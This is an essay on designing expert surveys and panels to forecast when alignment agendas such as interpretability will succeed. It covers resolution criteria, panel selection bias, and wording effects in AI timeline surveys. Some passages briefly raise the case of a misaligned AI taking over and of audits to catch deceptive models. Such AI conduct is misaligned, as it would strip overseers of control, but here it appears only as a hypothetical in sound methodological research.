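Gao's essay contains better material for a middle course. One of his measures, circuit faithfulness, tests a proposed circuit, the small part of a network that supposedly produces a behaviour. Researchers replace the activity of everything outside the circuit with an average and check whether the behaviour survives. That average may come from text about the task or from everything the model was trained on. Gao's team used the broader average, a slightly stricter test than earlier work had applied. An organiser who wrote only "a faithful circuit" would leave open which average to use.

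The threshold is hard to set. Gao reports that the strongest measures researchers can devise give every existing technique a score of zero, so a criterion based on them might not be met for decades, while a weaker one could be met within the year. He also expects researchers to find flaws in today's measures as they develop better ones. A panel might correctly predict that someone will reach a given score by 2030, but by then the field may have stopped trusting the measure.

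Organisers can ask experts how much the result of a narrow test would change their forecast for the broad goal. Suppose an expert thinks a narrow test has a 60% chance of success by 2030. If it succeeds, she gives the broad goal a 40% chance by 2045, and if it fails, 5%. Her overall probability for the broad goal is then 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 5%, or 26%. The test result would raise her forecast by 14 points or lower it by 21, so the narrow question is worth asking. If she had answered 27% and 25%, the result would barely change her forecast, and the question would not be worth asking even if judges could settle it cleanly.

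### When events overtake the agenda

Gao also opened his own market on whether researchers would achieve ambitious interpretability by 2028, meaning a full understanding of how neural networks work. A reader asked whether the market would resolve YES if a misaligned AI took over, became superintelligent and then solved the problem for itself. Gao replied that he hadn't thought of this, because he thought AI capable of a takeover was extremely unlikely by 2028.

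He said he would resolve the market YES if people solved the problem with a lot of help from AI assistants. If AI killed everyone first, he would cancel it, or perhaps resolve it NO, since the agenda would have come too late. If people solved alignment without interpretability and came to understand neural networks only later, he leaned towards cancelling, because he thought this case doesn't matter when deciding today whether the agenda is a good one.

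Cancelling changes the probability that the market measures. Take the researcher from the first section, who gave her agenda a 70% chance of ever succeeding and whose median was the end of 2040. Suppose that of her 30% for "never", 10 points are for the problem being too hard and 20 for events overtaking the agenda. If the organisers throw out the cases where events overtake it, 80 points remain, and her chance of success rises to 70 out of 80, or 87.5%. Her median moves to the date when her original column reaches 40%, which is the end of 2035. A funder who saw only the 2035 date would expect results five years sooner than she does.

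The discarded cases also matter more than Gao allows. If another method is likely to make interpretability unnecessary, funders have a reason to spend less on interpretability, so they need to know that probability when comparing agendas. Organisers should therefore record "overtaken" as a separate outcome with its own criterion. For instance, they might count an agenda as overtaken once the number of people working on it full time has stayed below ten for two years, and reclassify it if it later succeeds.

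Nobody would be left to collect a bet on catastrophe or score a forecast of it, so a market price is a poor guide to its probability. Researchers can still ask a panel for that probability, as long as everyone understands that this part of the panel's answer can never be tested.

Judges can never confirm an answer of "never", only that nobody has succeeded yet. The organisers must still offer it, because an expert may have a good reason for choosing it. One sceptical view is that faithful explanations of AI systems become more complex as the systems do, until people can't use them. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* describes and disputes this view. If the organisers set a last date, such as the end of 2060, they can at least score what each expert said about the years before it.

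### Conditions on money, staff and AI

A date also depends on how much effort goes into the problem, and experts who aren't told how much to assume will assume different amounts. "Current funding" is too vague, since one expert may count only grants while another also counts staff at the large laboratories. The organisers should state a figure, a base year and what the figure covers, for example "$50 million a year from all sources, in 2026 dollars, until 2035". They should state the number of researchers separately, because funding can grow much faster than the supply of experienced people.

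Experts can also mistake a condition for evidence. Someone asked to "suppose that funding triples" may infer that funders must have seen a breakthrough and give an earlier date, when the funder wants to know what the money would do. A wording such as "suppose that a donor with no inside knowledge triples the budget next January" makes this much clearer. Only one of the conditions will come about, so the organisers can never score the answers to the others.

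AI assistance may soon matter more than the budget. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* (2026) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, puts the chance of an AI system training a more powerful successor without human involvement at 30% by 2027 and about 60% by the end of 2028. It also reports a demonstration in which AI agents beat baselines designed by Anthropic on a small safety research problem. Clark has an interest in the company's success, and success on a small problem doesn't show that AI agents could carry out a whole research agenda. Still, panelists who disagree about Clark's forecast will also disagree about when alignment will be solved.

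Two experts might both give an agenda a 60% chance of success by 2035 if AI reaches Clark's milestone by the end of 2028, and a 20% chance if it doesn't. If one gives the milestone a probability of 90% and the other 30%, their overall figures are 56% and 32%. An organiser who collected only the overall figures would report a dispute about interpretability, although the experts disagree only about how likely the milestone is.

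The criterion must also cover what AI systems may contribute to the result itself. A future AI might explain another model correctly in terms that no person can follow, and researchers would have to decide whether that counts. It wouldn't count under the strictest reading in the comments on Gao's essay, which requires the human to answer without delegating. A team could pass the audit described in the table above even if an AI did all the work. That audit suits a funder who wants to catch deceptive models, but someone who wants people to understand models would need a different test.

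### One vague question rewritten as four

The question "When will interpretability be solved?" can now become four questions. Each uses the audit in the table, with the deadline removed if the expert is asked to supply the date. All four assume that funding and staff stay at stated levels.

1. **Ever.** What is the probability that a team will ever pass the audit? Divide the remainder among three outcomes: the problem is too hard, events overtake the agenda, or a catastrophe ends the research.
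2. **Dates, if ever.** Suppose that a team does pass. By the end of which year would you give a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance that it has done so?
3. **A nearer step.** What is the probability that, by 31 December 2028, a team will pass the same audit on a model with public weights and at most ten billion parameters?
4. **AI assistance.** What is the probability that a team will pass the full audit by the end of 2035 if, by the end of 2028, an AI system has trained a more capable successor without human involvement? What is it if no system has? How likely is that milestone?

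If the same researcher answers 70% to the first question and gives a median of 2034 for the second, her answers imply a 35% chance of success by the end of 2034 (0.7 × 50%). The organisers can rebuild the rest of her table in the same way. They can also get a 90% date from the second question, which they couldn't get from her original table.

For the fourth question, she answers 60% if the milestone is reached and 20% if it isn't, and she gives the milestone a 50% chance. These answers imply an overall probability of 40%, which matches her table for 2035. If they had implied 55%, the organisers would have shown her both figures and asked which she stood by. People often discover that they hold inconsistent views about the same year, and it is better for them to do so before the report is published.

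Only the third question will be settled soon. A smaller model should be easier to audit, so an expert who gives it a lower probability than the full audit by the same date has probably misread one of the two questions. This researcher gives the smaller model 25%, and the full audit by 2028 5%. The organisers should also ask her now what her answer to the first question would be after a pass and after a failure, and record both, so that in 2029 she can't decide that she had expected the result.

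## Choosing the panel when the experts work on the agenda

The people who know most about an alignment agenda are usually the people working on it. An organiser who wants dates for interpretability will therefore invite interpretability researchers, whose salaries and reputations depend on the agenda. Their dates may be too early for three reasons. Researchers who expect quick success are more likely to join an agenda (entry). Enthusiasts may also be more likely to accept the invitation (response). And some respondents may give an earlier date than they believe, because money or standing depends on it (shading). Promising confidentiality may reduce shading, and a perfect response rate would remove the response effect, but neither would change who joined the field.

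### How honest estimates can produce an early date

In an invented example, a thousand researchers each honestly estimate how long a new agenda will take to succeed. Their estimates are log-normally distributed around a median of 12 years, so the logarithms of the estimates follow a bell curve. The standard deviation of the logarithms is 0.6, which puts about two-thirds of the estimates between 6.6 and 22 years. Researchers who estimate less than eight years join the agenda, and the rest work on something else.

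Eight years is 0.68 standard deviations below the median, since ln(8/12)/0.6 = −0.68, and about 25% of a bell curve lies below that point, so about 250 researchers join the agenda. Their median estimate is the 12.5th percentile of the original thousand, which is 1.15 standard deviations below the overall median, or 12 × e^(−1.15 × 0.6) ≈ 6 years. The 750 who stayed away have a median of about 14.5 years. An organiser who surveys everyone working on the agenda will therefore report a median of about six years, even if they all answer honestly, while the median for the whole thousand is twelve.

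Real researchers also choose an agenda because of a supervisor, a salary or a skill they already have, so the effect is probably weaker than this. But a cut-off of about eight years is plausible for alignment, because work finished after very capable AI arrives may be too late to help. When the organisers of a summit on existential risk surveyed AI safety leaders in February 2026, the median year for an even chance of AGI was 2033, seven years away.

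Selection into the field can also favor pessimists. Someone who expects AI companies to solve alignment in the course of ordinary engineering has little reason to make a career of it. Alignment researchers may therefore be more pessimistic than outsiders about alignment as a whole, yet more hopeful about their own agenda. People who change their minds also leave. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, for example, quit his safety job, so a panel drawn from current staff would miss him.

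Seniority may make the problem worse, since the leaders whom Berg and colleagues surveyed were unusually optimistic, perhaps because founding an organisation takes some optimism. This finding is about personality and doesn't show that the dates they forecast are too early, but an organiser who invites only heads of organisations for their eminence is also selecting for optimism.

### The guest list of a summit

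The February 2026 survey shows how much it can matter who is invited. The organisers defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, and 59 attendees agreed to have their answers published. The middle half of their estimates for the year by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving ran from 2031 to 2036. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, with answers from 5% to 95%. The survey did not ask when alignment would be solved.

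In the discussion that followed, one critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a cluster of ideas, circulated memos by central members of that cluster, polled the guests and then reported that leaders in the field agreed. The critic guessed that the cluster accounts for about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. The organisers accepted that the effect was real but thought it was smaller than the critic suggested, since many guests had formed their views long before and had probably answered before engaging with the memos.

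Another commenter pointed out that people who think AGI is far away are less likely to become safety leaders, so the survey would understate the spread of views on dates. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the middle half of AI researchers' answers for the full automation of work ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120. The choice of whom to invite probably explains a good part of the difference, but it can't explain all of it, because the 2023 survey asked about a stricter milestone and its answers are more than two years older.

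A third commenter suggested that organisers test a panel's diversity by asking, for each school of thought, whether they invited the few people who most strongly criticise the consensus. One attendee estimated that about two and a half of the five schools on this commenter's list were decently represented. Organisers of an interpretability panel could apply the same test by listing the best-known published criticisms of the agenda and checking whether they invited the critics.

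Inviting more people with the same background helps very little. In *Future Prospects for Energy Technologies*, a review of elicitations on energy costs, Verdolini, Anadón and colleagues report that extra experts can add little after as few as three or four, because people who draw on the same knowledge make similar errors. If the errors of any two experts have a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* experts are worth *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, four experts are worth 1.6 independent ones, twenty are worth 1.9, and even a very large panel is worth no more than two. If five of the twenty had a different background, and their errors were unrelated to those of the other fifteen, the panel would be worth about three.

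### Who replies

Suppose the organisers in the invented example invite all thousand researchers. Half of the 250 who work on the agenda reply, but only one in ten of the other 750 do, since they have less reason to care. That gives 125 replies from insiders and 75 from outsiders, with a median estimate of about seven years. The overall response rate is 20%, and readers who see only that figure can't tell that insiders are heavily overrepresented.

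Actual response rates are often lower. O'Brien and colleagues heard from about 10% of the people they invited, as did Field, and Bensinger heard from 38%. A response rate for each group is more useful than an overall rate. *Stakeholder views about the responsibilities of principal investigators*, a study of clinical trials, reports that 33% of the people invited to its expert panels took part, and 40% of those invited to its survey. It adds that investigators on industry-funded trials were the least likely to answer the survey, so readers know whose views may be missing.

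### Investigators forecasting their own trials

Clinical trials give some of the best evidence on how people forecast their own research, because the outcomes are known within a few years. For *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* (2022), Benjamin, Hey and colleagues emailed the lead investigators of 4,443 newly registered trials, and 740 (16.7%) replied. Each respondent gave the probabilities that their trial would find a statistically significant benefit, recruit its planned number of patients and finish by its registered date.

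| Event | Average forecast | How often it happened | Trials checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant benefit on the main outcome | 60% | 43% | 104 |
| Full recruitment | 79% | 43% | 281 |
| Finished on time | 72% | 13% | 536 |

The investigators were too optimistic about everything, most of all about when they would finish. A third of them gave at least a 90% chance of finishing on time.

About 27% of completed trials from the same period had finished on time. An outsider who gave that probability for every trial would have had an average squared error of 0.14, against 0.52 for the investigators. Perfect forecasts score 0, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. Benjamin and colleagues worked out the 27% afterwards, so nobody could have used that exact figure when the trials began, but an outsider with a rough idea of how often trials run late would still have beaten the investigators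 easily.

The investigators did have some idea of whether their treatments would work, but almost none of whether their trials would finish on time. In pairs of trials where one showed a benefit and the other didn't, the investigator of the successful trial had given the higher probability of benefit about three times in four. For finishing on time, the figure was 55%, barely better than chance. If alignment researchers are similar, organisers should give more credence to their views on whether an agenda can succeed than to their predicted dates.

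It is hard to say why the investigators were so optimistic. Benjamin and colleagues mention the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own projects will take, which would be an honest error. They also suggest that some investigators may have shaded their forecasts upward, despite private doubts, because they felt they ought to project confidence. Others may not have tried very hard, since the survey was unpaid and took five minutes. Self-selection probably contributed too, because people tend not to launch trials they consider hopeless, although about 15% of investigators put the chance of a significant benefit at 10% or less.

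However, Benjamin and colleagues cite an earlier study in which neurologists who worked on a trial were no more optimistic about the treatment than independent experts. If this is common, much of the optimism is shared across the whole specialty, and an organiser who replaces an agenda's own staff with other alignment researchers may not get rid of it.

The comparison with alignment is limited because the investigators were judging dates they had often set themselves, for projects with a fixed plan, and an alignment agenda has neither. The low response rate is less worrying than it looks, because Benjamin and colleagues looked up 100 investigators who hadn't replied and found that their citation records, and mostly their trials, resembled those of the people who had. This check can't show whether the non-respondents were equally optimistic. But even if only the 740 who replied were too hopeful,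 they are a large group of people running real trials.

### When industry is gloomier than academia

In nuclear power, industry experts were the least hopeful about their own technology, whereas they should be the most hopeful if money were the main influence on experts' answers. *The future costs of nuclear power using multiple expert elicitations* (Anadón, Nemet and Verdolini, 2013) combined three elicitations in which 67 American and European experts estimated the cost of building reactors in 2030. After allowing for reactor type, research budget and region, industry experts' median estimates were about 32% above those of academics, and public-sector experts' were 14% above.

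Anadón and colleagues suggest that people in industry think more about labour, materials, licences and permits, which academics rarely have to deal with. They also found that American experts expected costs about 22% lower than Europeans did, and note that Europe had built reactors more recently and seen them run over budget. In both comparisons, the people with more experience of building were less optimistic. We can't be sure experience is the reason, since an industry that hopes for subsidies might also gain from quoting high costs.

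The experts' own interests may have mattered more when they discussed budgets. In two of the three elicitations, they could recommend a level of public research spending, and their recommendations ranged from 1.5 to 20 times the existing level. The field may have been short of money, but organisers should expect the same pattern if they ask alignment researchers how much funding their own agenda needs.

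The nuclear result doesn't hold for every technology. Verdolini, Anadon and colleagues, in *The effects of expert selection, elicitation design, and R&D assumptions*, found that neither employer nor nationality affected experts' central estimates for solar panels. Nemet, Anadon and Verdolini, in *Quantifying the effects of expert selection and elicitation design on experts’ confidence*, pooled 16 elicitations covering 169 experts and five energy technologies. Each expert's best case was a cost they saw only a 10% chance of beating. Academics' best cases were more optimistic than industry experts' for nuclear power and carbon capture, but less optimistic for biofuels. Academics' ranges were also about 12% wider on average.

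Nemet and colleagues think solar experts agreed because companies had installed so many panels that people in industry and universities had seen much the same evidence. Few of the nuclear experts had seen a new reactor built. Alignment is closer to nuclear power, so experts' employers may well affect their forecasts, but nobody can say in advance in which direction. A researcher at a leading AI company has an interest in sounding reassuring, but she may also have watched a method work on a small model and fail on a large one. A researcher at a non-profit organisation may have reason to overstate the problem's difficulty, because hard problems attract grants.

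### Dates announced in public

Some potential panellists have already publicly committed to a position. OpenAI's Superalignment team had a four-year target, due in about mid-2027. Jan Leike, who helped lead the team, published *Alignment is not solved* in January 2026, so he didn't think anyone had reached the goal by then.

Anthropic has a similarly dated goal, which Dario Amodei has described as interpretability that can reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. That year hasn't begun, and when it ends, people will be able to dispute whether Anthropic met the goal, because it doesn't define "most" or list the problems that count.

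Eric Ho, who runs the interpretability company Goodfire, has made the boldest claim. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, a host asked him whether people would ever confidently understand a network's inner workings, and in what year. Ho replied that "in 2028 we're gonna figure it all out" and told his hosts to hold him to it. That deadline is still more than two years away, but earlier in the interview he had said that Goodfire couldn't yet make precise edits to a model without side effects. Leo Gao's report that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures also suggests that much work remains.

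It would be unfair to treat these dates as evidence of shading. A target date helps a company recruit and focus its effort, and Ho gave his year in a quick-fire round after calling himself "very biased" about whether the problem could be solved. A host joked that 2028 was just in time for Ho's next funding round. Fusion companies' dates raise the same difficulty because investors are part of their audience.

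These statements make it harder for panel members to report their private forecasts. A founder who has told investors that his company will succeed in 2028, but privately thinks it has an even chance of succeeding by 2034, will find it awkward to write 2034 on a form with his name on it. The organisers can make this easier by asking for the public target and the private forecast separately, and by promising to publish forecasts only for whole groups.

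### Whether insiders know best

Defenders of an all-insider panel can argue that insiders give earlier dates because they are better informed and know which unpublished experiments worked and which failed. Insiders may also have chosen their agenda because it is the most tractable, in which case a forecast of six years could be right for it even if most agendas take twelve.

In the invented example, this depends on why the thousand estimates differed. If the true time was 12 years and the differences came entirely from error, the people who joined had erred towards optimism, and their six-year median is half the true figure. If the differences came entirely from knowledge, the insiders are right. If error and knowledge contributed equally to the variance, an insider's estimate of six years should be adjusted to about 8.5, which is halfway between 6 and 12 on a logarithmic scale (the square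 root of 6 × 12).

A panel can't work out the proportions from its own answers. They would have to come from a record of past forecasts, which is one reason to score experts on questions with known answers. The trial investigators' record gives some guidance, since it suggests they knew a fair amount about the science and very little about the schedule. It doesn't support leaving insiders out, because outsiders who have never trained a model may not know what it takes to meet a criterion.

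Researchers who have left an agenda are especially useful panellists. Someone who worked on interpretability for three years and then left knows nearly as much as those who stayed and has less of a stake in the outcome. Organisers can find such people by checking who is named on an agenda's papers from a few years ago but no longer works on it. Former researchers may judge the agenda too harshly, though, while current ones may judge it too favourably.

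### Correcting for the panel's interests

**A quota of sceptics and outsiders.** The simplest remedy is to reserve places for people who doubt the agenda and for people outside it. The size of each group's share might matter more than organisers expect. In the invented example, every insider's estimate is below eight years and every outsider's is above, so a panel that is half insiders has a median of about eight years, well short of twelve. With one-third insiders the median is about eleven years, and it reaches twelve only with one-quarter, the same share as among the thousand. Nobody knows the right share for a real agenda, so the organisers should report each group's median separately and not present the mixed figure as neutral.

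Sceptics have interests too. A researcher who doubts interpretability may work on another agenda that competes for the same grants, or may have staked their reputation on interpretability failing. Sceptics also have little reason to spend hours on a problem they consider hopeless, so the organisers should pay them. Even basic variety was hard to achieve in the energy elicitations, where only slightly more than half of the panels that Verdolini and colleagues reviewed had at least one member each from academia, government and industry.

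An organiser running panels on two agendas can ask every expert when each agenda will succeed. These invented results show the median forecasts in years.

| Who answered | Interpretability | Scalable oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability researchers | 8 | 14 |
| Scalable oversight researchers | 12 | 9 |

Each group dates its own agenda about a third earlier than the other group does. This can't be because one group is more optimistic, since that group would give early dates for both agendas, or because one agenda is easier, since both groups would then date it earlier. But we can't tell from the table whether insiders' dates are too early or outsiders' too late, or whether the insiders' early dates come from entry, shading or better information. A third group with no stake in either agenda, such as experienced forecasters, would help show whether the insiders' or the outsiders' dates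 are off.

**Disclosure.** Each expert should declare their employer, sources of funding, shares in any relevant company and any date they have already publicly predicted for solving alignment problems. Readers can then compare answers from experts with different interests, though the declarations don't correct anyone's answer. Declarations can also identify people. On a panel of fifteen, "founder of an interpretability company" may point to one person, who might then adjust their answer because readers could trace it to them. The organisers can publish broad categories, each containing several people, and keep the details on file.

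The organisers could also try to measure shading directly, by telling a random half of the insiders that their names will appear next to their answers and promising the other half confidentiality. A panel is usually too small for this, though a larger survey of the field could work. With ten people in each half and the same scatter as in the invented example, the named group's dates would have to be about 40% shorter before the organisers could confidently tell shading from chance.

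The organisers should report how many insiders, former insiders, sceptics and outsiders they invited, and how many in each group finished. They can look up what non-respondents have published, as Benjamin and colleagues did, and send them one short question, such as whether success is more likely before or after 2035. If the people who declined the full exercise mostly answer "after", the panel's median is probably too early. A ten-second answer is a poor forecast, but it is better than assuming that non-respondents agree with respondents.

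## How the wording of the question moves the date

Even with a sound panel, the wording of the question can shift the forecast dates by decades. The best evidence comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace that has surveyed people who publish at leading AI venues four times since 2016. Its 2023 survey, which also included the question about explanations in 2028, contained a large randomised experiment on how to ask for a date. The experiment covered milestones in what AI will be able to do, and nobody appears to have run a similar one on alignment.

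### Two formats, two dates

Grace and colleagues used two formats for every milestone. In the fixed-year format, respondents estimated the probability of reaching the milestone within 10, 20 and 40 years. In the fixed-probability format, they estimated how many years it would take for the probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Half of the respondents were randomly assigned to each format for the whole survey, so a large gap between the halves has to come from the format.

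Both formats concern the same curve *F*(*t*), so people with settled views should produce the same curve either way, but the respondents didn't. In the fixed-probability format, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", within 17 years, by 2040. In the fixed-year format, it reached 50% after 34 years, in 2057. The fixed-year format also produced later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

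*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) tabulates the raw answers, which show the gap just as clearly. Among respondents who gave dates, the median was 5 years for a 10% chance and 20 years for a 50% chance. Among those who gave probabilities, the median was 10% at 10 years and 50% at 40 years. At 20 years, the point that appears in both sets of answers, the median chance was 50% for those who gave dates and 30% for those who gave probabilities.

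The choice of question format moved the combined forecast by 17 years. This is a larger change than the one between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when the forecast moved 13 years earlier over a period that included the release of ChatGPT.

Nobody has tested why the formats differ, but one likely reason is that anyone asked for the year when the chance reaches 90% has to accept that it will get there. The interpretability researcher in the first section gave her agenda a 30% chance of never succeeding, so she has no such year. She could type an absurdly large number. Some respondents evidently did, because the average answer for a 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence was about 457,000 years, while the median was 50. Or she could answer as though success were certain, which would bring her median from 14 years away to 8, nearly the halving that Grace and colleagues found.

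The premise probably explains less of the gap for AI capabilities than it would for her, since few researchers think human-level AI is impossible. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian press report, describes a 2026 Cybernews survey of 103 researchers, of whom only 3.9% said AGI cannot be built. The gap may also arise because people hesitate to write a high probability beside any particular year, or because they take the years on the form as a hint about what the organisers consider reasonable.

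### From three answers to one year

Each respondent supplied only three points on a curve. Grace and colleagues estimated the rest by fitting a gamma distribution, a smooth curve with two adjustable numbers, to each person's points. They then averaged everyone's curves year by year. If one respondent gives 90% by 2035 and another gives 10%, the average for 2035 is 50%, although neither thinks the chance is even. The average of 1,714 such curves crosses 50% in 2047, the headline year for high-level machine intelligence.

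That average gives the two formats roughly equal weight, so it falls between 2040 and 2057. If the organisers had used only one format, newspapers would have reported one of those years instead.

Adamczewski criticises fitting gamma curves to the answers, because a curve with two adjustable numbers usually can't pass through three points. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. But when he used curves that match every answer exactly, the combined results barely changed, so the poor fit affects them far less than the question format does.

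A worse fault of the gamma for alignment is that it always climbs to 100%, so it converts a belief in "never" into a date in some distant century. Organisers can avoid this by splitting the curve into two parts, *F*(*t*) = *p* × *G*(*t*), where *p* is the probability that the agenda ever succeeds and *G*(*t*) is the gamma curve for the date if it does. Three answers are too few to estimate *p* and the two parameters of *G* with any confidence, so organisers should ask for *p* directly.

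### Every task or every occupation

Grace and colleagues also asked 774 respondents when all occupations would be fully automatable, meaning that machines could do any job better and more cheaply than human workers. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should be able to do every job, or come close. But the combined forecasts for tasks and for occupations were decades apart in every edition of the survey.

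| Survey | Even chance: every task | Even chance: every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The 2042 figure in the last row comes from the newest edition, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026. About 10% of the people invited replied. The organisers think they probably reached too few researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the venues AI Impacts draws on.

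The organisers don't know why the gap is so large. The tasks question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and the occupations question didn't. The occupations question also came at the end of a series, just after respondents had estimated when the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and had then tried to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest job to automate may well have led them to give a later date for all occupations.

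Or respondents may have misread the question. Sarma and colleagues describe full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, although the question told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". If careful reviewers can read it that way, respondents hurrying through a long survey could too.

The two questions differ in several ways at once, so the survey can't show which difference matters. To find out, the organisers would have to vary the noun (tasks or occupations), the premise and the order separately, which would take eight versions.

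The wording of a question can affect the trend in forecasts as well as the dates. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for every task moved one year earlier, while the date for every occupation moved 28 years later. An organiser who had asked only one of the questions would have reported a trend that the other contradicted. Some readers, including Sarma and colleagues, still trust the trend and ignore the dates, because they consider the direction of change robust and the exact years highly sensitive to definitions. Since 2022 both dates have moved earlier, which fits their view.

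Adamczewski found that people cite the tasks date far more often than the occupations date. He would rather publish one combined estimate, 2073, so that nobody can pick the more convenient year. His worry is justified, but no respondent was asked for a combined date, so printing both dates in the same sentence is better.

### Asking how far instead of when

Organisers can also fix a date and ask how much progress the field will have made by then. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a question of this kind alongside an ordinary date question. Both used a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, of the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that an AI can complete 80% of the time. The best AI scored 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports these median answers.

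| Group | Length expected by end of 2026 | Even chance of reaching 8 hours | Date of 8 hours if the first answer's pace continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) | 3.5 hours | 2028 | Autumn 2027 |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 | Autumn 2027 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 | End of 2027 |

The last column is an extrapolation. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months means doubling about every seven months, and at that pace reaching 8 hours would take less than nine months more. The three groups nearly agreed about the end of 2026, yet their dates for 8 hours were nine years apart. It seems more likely that people asked for a distant date stop extrapolating and rely on a general sense of how long things take, but the public may instead expect progress almost to stop in 2027. This wasn't an experiment, so we can't rule out either explanation.

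Grace and colleagues also asked how much of the distance to human-level performance the respondent's own area had covered since the respondent started working in it. An area that covered 40% in ten years would need fifteen more to cover the remaining 60% at the same speed. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years that respondents gave for every task when asked directly, and far from the 93 for every occupation. This method would be risky for interpretability, because today's techniques score zero on the strictest measures Leo Gao describes, so the projection would never reach success.

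### Anchors, order and premises

An anchor is a number that people see before answering and that pulls their answers towards it. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which Karger and colleagues asked college graduates to estimate the risk of human extinction from AI. One group first saw the odds of some unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Its estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the ordinary way.

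Grace is sceptical of this result in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its survey methods. She writes that, to her knowledge, researchers have observed it only once, and that nobody has shown the lower answers to be more accurate. She adds that if seeing a few examples changed people's minds so much, those who had thought longest about AI risk should give lower figures, but they give similar or slightly higher ones. The experiment also changed the examples and the form of the answer at the same time. It asked laypeople to judge a tiny probability, so it tells us little about experts choosing a year. However, the early end of an alignment forecast does involve small probabilities, such as the chance that a team will pass a demanding audit within two years, and a list of example odds might affect those.

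No one appears to have tested whether showing experts a date moves their own dates. AI Impacts may have shown them one by accident, because its 2023 invitation linked to its earlier surveys, and the summary of the 2016 paper focuses on timelines. Grace considered whether the links would reveal that the survey covered extinction, but not whether they would influence the years people gave. Any such effect was too weak to keep the 2023 forecast from coming out 13 years earlier than the previous one.

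There is even less evidence on the effect of question order. Asking about a sequence of occupations before the final question may have pushed the date later, but the other differences make this impossible to confirm. The closest thing to a test is O'Hagan's taxi exercise, which was small and concerned journey times.

Naming a cause can also raise an estimate. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power, and others for the chance that this would happen because people couldn't control AI. The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. Yet 51% of respondents gave it at least a 10% chance, against 47% for the general question. The median for the specific question was twice as high, 10% against 5%, but mostly because people round their answers to 5 or 10. The four-point difference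 between 51% and 47% could be chance.

Some changes of wording had no effect. Grace and colleagues added an example about bias to their description of AI safety research for half of the respondents, and the answers came out the same.

### What carries over to alignment

Wording may matter even more for alignment than for AI capabilities, because some alignment researchers think their problem may be impossible to solve, and the fixed-probability format works worst for them. If the gap between the formats comes mostly from assuming that the milestone will arrive, it should be wider for interpretability than for human-level AI.

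This affects an earlier result, in which AI researchers gave an even chance that at least some leading systems in 2043 will explain their actions accurately. The organisers chose the year, and this fixed-year format tends to produce late dates. If the same doubling applied, respondents asked to supply the year themselves would have put the even chance around 2033. Nobody knows whether it does, but a funder who uses 2043 as a central estimate should know that different wording might have produced a date ten years earlier.

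AE Studio's items on being "on track to solve" alignment and on "significant progress" describe different events, so the gap between the answers isn't evidence of a framing effect. To test for framing, the organisers would have to keep the event fixed and change only the words, for example by asking half the respondents when a team will pass the audit and the other half when the last of its stated requirements will be met. If the question about requirements produced later dates, it would resemble the occupations question, where people considered the hardest part first. That wording could well improve the forecast. The trial investigators in the previous section were far too optimistic about finishing on time, and thinking about the last obstacle might have made them less so.

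### A procedure for organisers

The organisers should write two versions of the date question and assign them to experts at random. Both versions first ask for the probability that the agenda will ever succeed, so that experts don't have to assume it will. They then ask about the extremes before the middle, as in the staged question in the first section. For the audit described earlier, the two versions might look like this.

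| | Fixed-year form | Fixed-probability form |
|---|---|---|
| First | What is the probability that a team will ever pass the audit? You may answer 0%. | What is the probability that a team will ever pass the audit? You may answer 0%. |
| Then | How likely is it by the end of 2028? By the end of 2046? | Suppose a team does pass. By the end of which year would you give a 10% chance that it has done so? A 90% chance? |
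| Last | How likely is it by the end of 2031? By the end of 2036? | By the end of which year would you give a 50% chance? |

An "already happened" option is worth adding when respondents could think the criterion has been met. In the Cybernews survey, 22.3% of the researchers said that AGI already exists, and a form that offered only future dates would not have recorded that answer.

To compare the two forms, the organisers multiply the probabilities from the fixed-probability form. If a typical respondent to that form gives a 70% chance that the problem will ever be solved and, assuming it will be, an even chance that this happens by the end of 2036, her answers imply a 35% chance of a solution by then. If a typical respondent to the fixed-year form gives 20% for the same date, wording alone produces a range of 20% to 35%.

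Survey designers can also test whether the years listed on the form affect the answers. Half of the people who get the fixed-year form could see 2028, 2031, 2036 and 2046, and the other half 2028, 2031, 2036 and 2076. Both groups give a probability for 2036. If the group that sees 2076 gives a lower probability, the listed years are acting as anchors.

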